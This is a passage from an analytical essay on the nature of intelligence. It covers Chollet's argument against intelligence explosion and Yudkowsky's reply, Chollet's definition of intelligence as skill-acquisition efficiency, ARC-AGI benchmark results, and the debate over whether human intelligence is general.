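Chollet used the cultural view to argue against superintelligence in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), two years before he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The explosion is the runaway process that Good expected, in which machines design ever better machines. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

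Chollet first argues that intelligence is always specialised for a situation. A human brain is adapted to a body with hands that grasp and eyes on a moving head, so it might not keep an octopus's body alive for more than a few days. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems, because its past is a guide to its future. A program that always gives a coin a 73 per cent chance of landing heads works perfectly for only one kind of biased coin. A more general rule, due to Laplace, puts the chance of heads at (h + 1)/(h + t + 2) after h heads and t tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about two-thirds, and with enough flips its estimate approaches the bias of any coin. A person is more general still, and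 would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

This is a convincing answer to the theorem. Chollet can still argue that a mind needs experience of each new situation, but as Yudkowsky observes, a machine might need three days of it rather than thirty years. Yudkowsky's other example, that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, helps him less because it took about 400,000 people to get the Apollo astronauts there.

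Chollet argues that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have met few ideas and learned no writing, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. He concludes that a superhuman brain in a human body today would probably achieve no more than a clever person does. Yudkowsky answers that species tend to evolve to depend on whatever is always present. Human vision needs light in childhood to develop properly, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. He adds that engineers could design a mind that needs less help. Go players had built up their knowledge over many generations, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from.

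AlphaGo Zero refutes any general claim that a machine cannot outdo an accumulated human tradition on its own. But Go has exact rules, so the program could simulate millions of games. A machine testing a drug would have to wait to see whether patients recovered. Yudkowsky allows for some delay of this sort. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers did not speed up to match, progress might be only fifty times faster. Chollet's argument, however, requires almost no speed-up, and he gives no good reason to expect that.

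Chollet's third argument concerns people with exceptional IQs. If brains mattered most, he argues, such people would solve the great outstanding problems and gain extraordinary power, and they generally don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees up to a point and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy whose life turned out sadly. But exceptional ability does make a difference. Harrison Kell and colleagues (2013) followed 320 people who had scored in roughly the top 1 in 10,000 on reasoning tests before they were 13. By 38, about 44 per cent had doctorates, and the group had successful careers, though not the extraordinary power Chollet describes.

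Yudkowsky objects that the whole range of human intelligence is tiny. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than his neighbour's or ten thousand times faster, and it would have been a mistake to conclude that nobody could build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee couldn't. He is right that variation among humans sets no upper limit on intelligence. For the same reason, though, we can't tell from the achievements of geniuses how much a mind far outside the human range would achieve.

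Finally, Chollet argues that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. No individual could build an AI from scratch, so no individual AI will build a better one. Civilisation as a whole already improves itself, and on his account better brains will only add to a process that has been going on for a long time. (Whether research becomes harder as it advances is a separate question about that process.)

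Yudkowsky's main answer is to ask why the same argument does not apply to chimpanzees. They too live in an environment and depend on others, yet humans still became much more capable than they are. Chimpanzees given free use of our libraries would not build a civilisation, because using a library requires a brain that can learn to read. The closest thing to a real test is the bonobo Kanzi, who grew up among people and learned to understand spoken English. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, he responded correctly to 72 per cent of several hundred requests, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. The girl went on to learn far more. Culture helped Kanzi learn a great deal, but some difference between the species, presumably in the brain, limited how much he could learn.

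This is the best objection to the claim that culture explains everything. It does not show that brains account for most of what humans can do, because people with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without farms or writing. Henrich thinks that culture and brains evolved together: larger brains became an advantage when there was useful knowledge to learn, and they made more knowledge possible. A modest change in the brain may therefore have made cumulative culture possible, with most of the gap between people and chimpanzees opening up later as knowledge accumulated. If so, a better brain might make an enormous difference, but only after a long time. A machine may not have to wait, because it can start with the knowledge that humans have already written down, as large language models do when they learn from vast amounts of text.

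### Superintelligence as a group

In *A brain in a vat cannot break out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen reached a conclusion close to Chollet's. He argued that minds depend on rich interaction with the world through senses and actions, so a program shut inside a computer could not become superintelligent by thinking alone. He thought superhuman intelligence could arise, but only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain.

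Heylighen makes a good case against the isolated program, but his "only" goes too far. A machine with cameras, laboratories and an internet connection is not isolated. And if knowledge grows through exchange between many agents, his argument doesn't require any of them to be human. Barak similarly argues against Chollet that someone who could simulate a larger and faster population of merely average people would accelerate scientific discovery.

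Bostrom's book already includes this possibility. One of the three forms of superintelligence he describes is collective, a system of many lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. The cultural argument is therefore compatible with his definition and even offers it some support, because scientific institutions already do things that no individual could do. But the argument weakens the idea of a solitary genius that becomes superhuman by improving its own brain, relying little on anyone else's knowledge.

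Henrich's equation suggests how a society of machines might differ from ours. Programs can copy a skill exactly, which would make α zero, so even a small group would never lose its equivalent of the fishing net. But if every copy is identical, β is also zero, and copying the best member produces no improvement. New ideas would have to come from deliberate experiments or from differences between members. The group could share a discovery with every member at once, whereas people have to teach each new generation from the beginning.

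Larger groups are not always better, however. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum and had four strong young players to advise them. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is a slow way to share thoughts. Machines might combine much better. It matters little to him whether a superintelligence is one agent or a hundred, provided that it seems from the outside to pursue goals coherently. Human civilisation rarely does that, so a network could outperform every individual at nearly everything without being the single-minded agent that people usually imagine when they worry about superintelligence.

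## What follows if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills?

Anna seemed more intelligent than Ben because she got the same mark after much less teaching. François Chollet turned this everyday judgement into a formal definition two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion. On his account, we can infer little about intelligence from a skill unless we know what it took to acquire it.

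### How to buy a skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers had spent decades measuring the wrong thing. In the 1970s, many people thought a machine would need planning, learning and good judgement to play chess well, because humans do. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of moves, but its builders had learned little that applied outside similar board games. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could presumably have learned much else, but we can't infer the same about a machine whose programmers built in its ability to play.

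According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by supplying more data. If an engineer solves a type of IQ puzzle and writes the method down as a program, the program will score well, but Chollet thinks it is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it. An example of the second approach is a program that stores millions of video game situations, each paired with a good move, and handles a new situation by copying the move from the most similar one. With enough examples it would play superbly, but it would still be useless in a situation unlike any of them.

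His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it. It had also learned only a limited version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over ...". The scope is the set of tasks someone chooses for the comparison, each with a value. Efficiency depends on three other quantities. Priors are anything helpful for a task that the system has before it starts learning that task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a good solution must go beyond what was enough in training.

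He illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A program learns that the answer for −0.75 is "no" and the answer for 0.15 is "yes". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "yes". If the test then includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", that rule fails, but a longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would succeed.

To put numbers on these ideas, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Take the shortest program that would solve the task well enough, and suppose it is 1,000 bits long. If someone with access to the untrained system would need only another 800 bits to specify that solution, the system's priors are 0.2. For experience, one works out how much each piece of training data could shorten the part still to specify, adds up the results and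 divides by the same 1,000. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction that would still need specifying even with access to the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training data perfectly. The formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD/(P + E)]

Here ω is the value someone places on the task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, GD is generalisation difficulty, P is priors and E is experience. The sum (Σ) covers every course of training that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score. Roughly, a system is intelligent if it needs little information to solve valuable tasks that its training did not fully prepare it for.

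### Three programs with the same score

Suppose three programs, Quick, Slow and Fixed, sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and each gets 95 per cent of new photographs right. Quick learned to do this from ten labelled photographs and Slow from ten thousand. Fixed was built with the skill and cannot learn anything.

Let the shortest good solution again be 1,000 bits long, and let Quick and Slow both start with priors of 0.2. Each of Quick's ten photographs gives it 80 bits of relevant new information, or 800 in all, so its experience is 0.8. Slow takes in so little of each photograph that most of what the next one offers is still new to it. If the average is 40 bits, ten thousand photographs offer 400,000 bits, and Slow's experience is 400. With a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 for both, and leaving out the value and skill terms, which are the same for both, the scores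 are

Quick: 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

Slow: 0.5/(0.2 + 400) ≈ 0.00125

Quick is therefore about 400 times as intelligent as Slow on this task, although someone who only used the two programs could not tell them apart. The true gap would probably be wider, because after ten thousand photographs less of the test is new to Slow, which lowers its generalisation difficulty.

Fixed scores zero because it had the whole solution from the start, which left it nothing to generalise. In Chollet's vocabulary it is a "skill program", a static result of intelligence, and the credit belongs to the people or the training process that made it. It would still score zero even if it could identify every mushroom on Earth, diagnose every disease and win every lawsuit.

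### Learning and doing

Many people would find it odd to give such a machine a zero. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, the engineer Eric Drexler suggests this is because we call children intelligent for their ability to learn but adults for their competence. An expert with severe amnesia might keep all her skill and learn nothing new. Learning and doing always go together in ordinary people, but AI developers typically separate them by training a system, testing it and then releasing it. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent-level AI could be a pool of resources for solving problems and need not be a single agent that keeps modifying itself.

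He is right that the two can exist separately, though the separation is less clear than it was. A language model's stored parameters usually stay the same while people use it, but a good model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game during a session and apply them until the session ends. It differs from Fixed in this respect, even if it forgets everything afterwards.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) distinguishes a stock from a flow. The stock is the information inside a system that helps it predict or control things that matter to its goals. The flow is the increase in that stock while the system learns, divided by the energy it uses up. A system that has finished learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic does not conclude that it has zero intelligence. Similarly, a retired millionaire who saves nothing this year is still rich.

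In Djordjevic's toy example, three simple agents choose between two actions. Each observation contains one bit that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. An agent that stores only the relevant bit and an agent that stores both are equally accurate in training, while an agent that stores only the irrelevant bit does no better than chance. Storing both bits takes 50 per cent more energy than storing only the relevant one, under his assumptions about how often each agent has to erase its memory. Across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the agent that stored only the relevant bit had a success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the agent that stored both.

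Quick is ahead on the flow, and all three mushroom programs tie on performance. It seems better to report both figures than to argue over which one to call intelligence. Chollet says that his definition is not the only valid one and that he wanted one useful to researchers. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue by the logician Yuri Gurevich, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

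### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Along with the definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might complete a symmetrical pattern, extend a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles, or pick out the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then sees a new grid and must work out the size of its partner, which can be up to 30 by 30 squares, and colour every square correctly.

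The rules differ from task to task, and Chollet kept some tasks secret so that developers could not prepare for them. The small number of examples limits experience. To limit priors, he left out words and familiar symbols and relied on what some psychologists call core knowledge, a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry that humans seem to have from birth or soon after.

The team that won the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models became much larger over the next few years without getting much better at the test. In 2024 the best competition score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests, and that December OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored about 76 per cent. But Chollet, in a post that the programmer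 Simon Willison reproduces, describes ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, so passing it shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about five minutes a task instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24 per cent at 20 cents a task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent.

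Some of this improvement may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, argues that developers can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, which leaves it little to work out on the real test. As evidence, the paper cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although nobody had told it the colour code or mentioned ARC.

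The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of short video games on a 64 by 64 grid, which the player controls with a few keys and sometimes by clicking on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so it has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and apply what it has learned to harder levels.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The score for the level is the baseline divided by the AI's number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

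When the test came out, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

| Release | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
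| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a version of GPT-6, invented a compact notation to keep track of objects and plans as it played the games. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, which makes the result more impressive. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but it acknowledges that Astra has surpassed people on this measure.

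### Whose efficiency, and in what?

Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Under standard conditions, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had already found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, did much better with this kind of memory (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

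Allowing the memory seems fair, since human players do not forget their reasoning after every move. Other harnesses are harder to accept. Researchers built one after studying a few of the public games, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Much of the improvement evidently came from the researchers' ingenuity. NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 per cent on the public games, and described this as evidence of what system design can do. The score then measures the efficiency of the whole system, and perhaps partly that of its designers.

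Priors are a greater difficulty. Chollet conceded in 2019 that quantifying them fully would generally be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems with similar priors. A person and a language model do not have similar priors. The model has learned from a vast amount of text, including much about puzzles and video games. If all of that counted as experience, Astra would be a far less efficient learner than any human player. Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the particular game, but nobody can say how much of the training data is relevant. Human players also bring years of experience, and some have presumably played a lot of games.

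No one can calculate the formula exactly, either. A blog post, *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, correctly describes generalisation difficulty as "completely uncalculateable", since no program can find the length of the shortest program for every possible result. Chollet has always said that researchers would need approximations, but the ARC scores are not really approximations of his formula, because they control some of its components and leave out the rest.

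The choice of actions as the unit also matters. Chollet listed other resources that one might want a learner to save, including computation, time, energy and risk, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls the decision to represent them all by a single number "opinionated". Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The foundation also estimates that the electricity to match a human brain's energy use would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra is about twice as efficient as people in actions, but hundreds of thousands of times less efficient in energy costs if the whole cost of its run is counted as energy.

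Even among machines, a ranking by efficiency depends on which resource is counted. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a program with no neural network that scores only 13 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 but costs $0.000035 a task, over 5,000 times less than the 2025 winner. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how to weigh accuracy against cost.

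All these tests also belong to one family of puzzles. Inkling 2 Small solves more than 80 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 and hardly any of ARC-AGI-3, so skill at the grid puzzles does not necessarily carry over even to the foundation's own games. Differences in memory may explain part of the gap. Chollet wrote in 2019 that one weakness of his test was the lack of evidence that ARC scores predict anything else. He speculated that a machine as good as a person at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but said he might be entirely wrong. ARC Prize is similarly cautious about Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

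### A faculty for acquiring skills

Chollet accepts much of the product view. In his view, skill at chess, law or mushrooms is something a system acquires, and having a lot of it doesn't prove intelligence. But he still thinks there is a faculty, which is the ability to acquire skills. This resembles Hand's aptitude for picking up competences, except that Chollet tries to control for what the learner already knew.

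The subtraction requires separating knowledge from the ability to learn, which is hard to do. Chollet divides what humans are born with into knowledge about the world, which a fair test should control for, and ways of learning, which he says are intelligence. In a footnote he admits that this division is subjective, because knowledge makes learning easier. For example, if a girl's literacy helps her learn chemistry, one could count it as prior knowledge and give her less credit, or count it as part of her ability to learn and give her more. Applying the definition therefore raises the dispute between the faculty view and the product view again.

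Machines raise the same problem. Astra had the ability to learn an unfamiliar game before it saw that game, so it had a faculty in Chollet's sense. Yet its developers produced that faculty by training, and training on many problems seems to be how models come to reason well about new ones. The evidence on human practice suggested that working at one task does little for unrelated ones, but machine training can evidently have broader effects, perhaps because it covers many more tasks and changes the whole network. If so, the ability to learn efficiently is also a product of training, though it takes much more training than skill at a single game.

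Efficiency is also a ratio, so it summarises how well Astra learns but doesn't cause the learning, just as fuel economy doesn't make a car move. Someone who explains Astra's success by its efficiency still has to say which processes make it efficient, and these could be as varied as the parts of an engine.

### Superhuman skill without superhuman efficiency

On Chollet's definition, as on Hand's, great skill does not require great intelligence. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games against itself to surpass the best Go players. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. If engineers could use this much practice to build a system that surpassed the best people at chemistry, law, strategy and everything else, it would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but Chollet could still call it a poor learner.

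Inefficient learning would also matter less for machines than for us, because a skill that one program has learned can be copied to others. If a program needs ten thousand photographs to learn to identify mushrooms, that matters little when a million people will use it.

This route to superintelligence depends on a supply of practice, and some problems offer hardly any. Doctors facing a new disease have only a few dozen cases, and a diplomat cannot rerun a crisis a million times. If the domains in Bostrom's definition include problems like these, a machine would also have to learn well from little practice to greatly outperform people in virtually all of them. The two kinds of superintelligence are therefore easier to separate in a single game than across the range of human work.

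The reverse combination is also possible. A new machine might need only half as much experience as a person to learn anything, yet know nothing when first switched on. Or, as Hand's account also allows, it might stop improving at the level of an ordinary expert. Chollet calls the highest skill a system can reach its potential. He treats this as separate from efficiency, which he compares only at a skill level that all the systems can reach.

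### How efficient could a learner be?

Efficiency must have some upper limit, because a learner cannot extract information that the evidence does not contain. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each experiment gives a yes or no answer. The best strategy rules out half of the remaining possibilities each time and identifies the rule after ten experiments. Even a superintelligence could not reliably do it in nine, so if a person needs twenty, a machine can be at most twice as efficient. Better prior knowledge could reduce the number of experiments needed, but under Chollet's formula the machine's score would be lowered to account for that knowledge.

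Chollet has drawn this conclusion himself. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compares improving it to making a ball rounder instead of making a tower taller. Towell agrees that intelligence is unlike height but thinks the post is mostly wrong. The limit is hard to dispute for a given task and given prior knowledge. It is less clear how close humans are to it, and in 2019 Chollet saw no reason to assume that human efficiency was the maximum. Astra's results suggest that typical players use at least twice as many actions as necessary, even in games that the foundation chose because people could solve them. The gap may be much wider for problems that people find unnatural.

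If intelligence is efficiency, it may make no sense to call a machine ten thousand times as intelligent as a person at many tasks, just as no boiler can turn more than all of its fuel's energy into heat. But a learner at the limit of efficiency could still take on a wider range of tasks, remember more, think faster or work on many problems at once. A machine that learned only twice as efficiently as people, but thought a thousand times faster and shared every discovery with a million copies of itself, could far outperform us in nearly every field.

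## Is human intelligence general in the first place?

People often picture superintelligence as a greater form of human general intelligence. This assumes that humans have general intelligence, an ability that applies to many different kinds of tasks. In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI publicly disagreed about whether humans have it.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through all the possible lines of play. Fast Company's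 *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his explanation that we seem general to ourselves because we can handle the problems we can imagine, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory a system built like a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he thought it amazing that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

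LeCun and Hassabis disagree partly about what "general" means. LeCun denies that people can handle every possible problem, but Hassabis never said they could. They also disagree about how far human ability extends beyond the tasks it evolved for.

### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out a fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can already do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and abstract reasoning. They answer that the same adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen, whom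 many consider the greatest chess player ever. Computers easily beat him, and writing a program that does so is not particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

The example shows that the best human player is far from the best possible player. That concerns how well people do a task, whereas generality concerns how many tasks they can do. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and less about skin than a dermatologist, but is still a general practitioner. Tasks that people cannot learn at all would be better evidence that they are specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than we do, but some blind people have learned to find their way around by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

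Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks they evolved to handle. Hassabis's remark about the 747 is a good reply, since our ancestors never had to design an aircraft. LeCun's side could answer that engineers reuse older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and that no single brain invented the aeroplane. Both points are true, but being able to reuse old abilities for so many new purposes is much of what people ordinarily mean by "general".

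The argument about blind spots is better. If people notice only the problems they can think of, their feeling of being general is poor evidence that they are. Still, we can describe some of the problems we can't solve. Suppose a doctor has to learn which combinations of 60 symptoms indicate a disease, and the answers follow no pattern. There are about 1.15 billion billion combinations, and each needs its own yes or no. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, so each would have to store more than 10,000 answers. Nobody could learn this, and nearly all possible problems of this size are equally patternless. In this sense Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems.

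### "No free lunch"

Chollet's essay against the intelligence explosion relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, and LeCun and his colleagues rely on it too. It is really a family of theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. A tiny example shows how they work. Emma and Frank are forecasting the weather, which is always either sun or rain. Emma predicts that tomorrow will be like today, and Frank predicts that it will be different. There are four possible two-day sequences:

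- sun, sun
- sun, rain
- rain, sun
- rain, rain

Emma is right in the first and last of the four sequences, and Frank is right in the other two. Someone who always predicts rain is also right in two. If all four sequences are equally likely, no forecasting method beats any other.

More data would not help. After a hundred sunny days, one possible sequence continues with sun and one with rain, and if every sequence is equally likely, the forecasters still have a 50 per cent chance of being right about the next day. Averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems, every method gets half of the unseen cases right.

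*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which it is harder to notice one's own assumptions. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the evidence, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. One fairly short formula that fits gives 9. Anyone who prefers 0 is assuming that the rule is probably simple.

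Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning, whether from experience or through evolution, can explain our preference for simple rules only by assuming an earlier bias toward them. They imagine creatures that are each born with one rule and die if it gives a wrong answer. If the original population has every rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 will do no better than chance on the next number. In real evolution, simple rules were more common from the beginning because simple arrangements of molecules can compute them.

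This result implies that learning cannot produce all of intelligence, because a learner with no initial preferences never learns to predict anything. But a slight preference for simple rules could be enough, and that is much less than most people mean by a faculty.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun instead concludes that a completely general intelligence is impossible, because any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues similarly that any learner that does well must be biased towards some range of tasks, so calling it general assumes a particular range, even if no one specifies it.

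### The world is not a random draw

The usual reply is that the theorem averages over problems that hardly ever arise. In most places, tomorrow's weather is more likely than not to resemble today's. If it does so 70 per cent of the time, Emma is right on 70 per cent of days and Frank on 30 per cent, so Emma's method is better. Frank's would be better only if the weather usually changed from one day to the next.

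Wolpert agrees that his theorems do not describe the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he writes that they should "in no sense" be read as advocating the assumption that all problems are equally likely, which he used as a tool for proving other results. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a precise condition for the version of the theorem about searching for the best option in a set. If all the problems in a collection are equally likely, every search method does equally well on average only if shuffling the values in any problem always gives another problem in the collection. For example, if the problems are to find the highest point in various hilly landscapes, the collection must also include every landscape made by cutting those hills into small squares and rearranging them. Igel and Toussaint think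 it unlikely that the problems people need to solve in practice meet this condition.

Evidence also suggests that very different real problems have something in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks still found patterns that held for new cases, although the data looked nothing like photographs. Goldblum and colleagues think this works because real data is usually much simpler than random data and neural networks prefer simple patterns. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences that followed simple rules, and so did even untrained networks of the same type. A learner with a bias towards simplicity is specialised in a sense, but that bias is useful in a great many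 subjects.

The theorem does refute one idea of general intelligence, a mind that would succeed in any conceivable world. In his MIRI-published reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that people would do badly in a universe where the future had no simple relation to the past. But a superintelligence would not need to do well there either. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, a commenter writes that the machines in question would "outperform humans in this universe".

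However, the reply does not show that human intelligence is especially broad. Chess and protein folding have plenty of structure, but people are much worse than machines at both because they can't hold enough in memory or calculate fast enough. How general human intelligence is depends on how well people do across the problems that actually arise, which no theorem can settle.

### Proteins and laundry

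Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is about resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and if there are infinitely many tasks, each gets almost nothing. They therefore expect specialists to outperform generalists, as they do in nature and in business, and would use separate AI systems for folding proteins and folding laundry. Their main example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that one problem.

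This is not decisive, because some skills, such as reading, help with many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several related tasks together can help with each of them, though they point out that tasks can also interfere with one another. They also accept that one system might do both kinds of folding well if it contained specialised parts. That is enough for Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a superintelligence to use the same machinery for everything. If specialised systems outperform general ones, the most likely superintelligence might be a large collection of them with something to coordinate their work.

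### What a brain could learn in principle

Hassabis's claim that brains can learn anything computable comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal machine of this kind can carry out any computation that any other can, given the right program. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory, and Hassabis thinks that brains and large AI models are roughly universal too.

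The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, uses a similar premise to argue that no machine could be more intelligent than people in any fundamental way. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he reasons that if a brain can run any program, its hardware limits it only in speed and memory. He argues that people can extend both, because the technology used to build a computer that thinks faster than a brain could also speed up our own thinking. A sceptic might suggest that some ideas require special hardware that humans lack. The astronomer Martin Rees, for example, thinks that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that any such hardware would itself be a kind of computer, so engineers could build an equivalent and connect it to a human brain, giving people the same range as intelligent machines.

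Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults cannot do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. Except in people with brain damage, he attributes such differences to "software", meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work of learning it. This is an extreme form of the product view, and it fits badly with the evidence that people who practise equally reach different levels. When Patel pointed out that identical twins have similar IQs even when raised apart, Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of the twins might lead adults to treat them alike. That is possible, but he had no evidence for any particular feature.

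Even if Deutsch is right about range, we can infer little from that about what anyone will achieve. A thirty-year-old laptop is also universal in his sense. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could rewire it in enough detail. If so, apes have hardware with much the same range as ours, yet they don't do physics.

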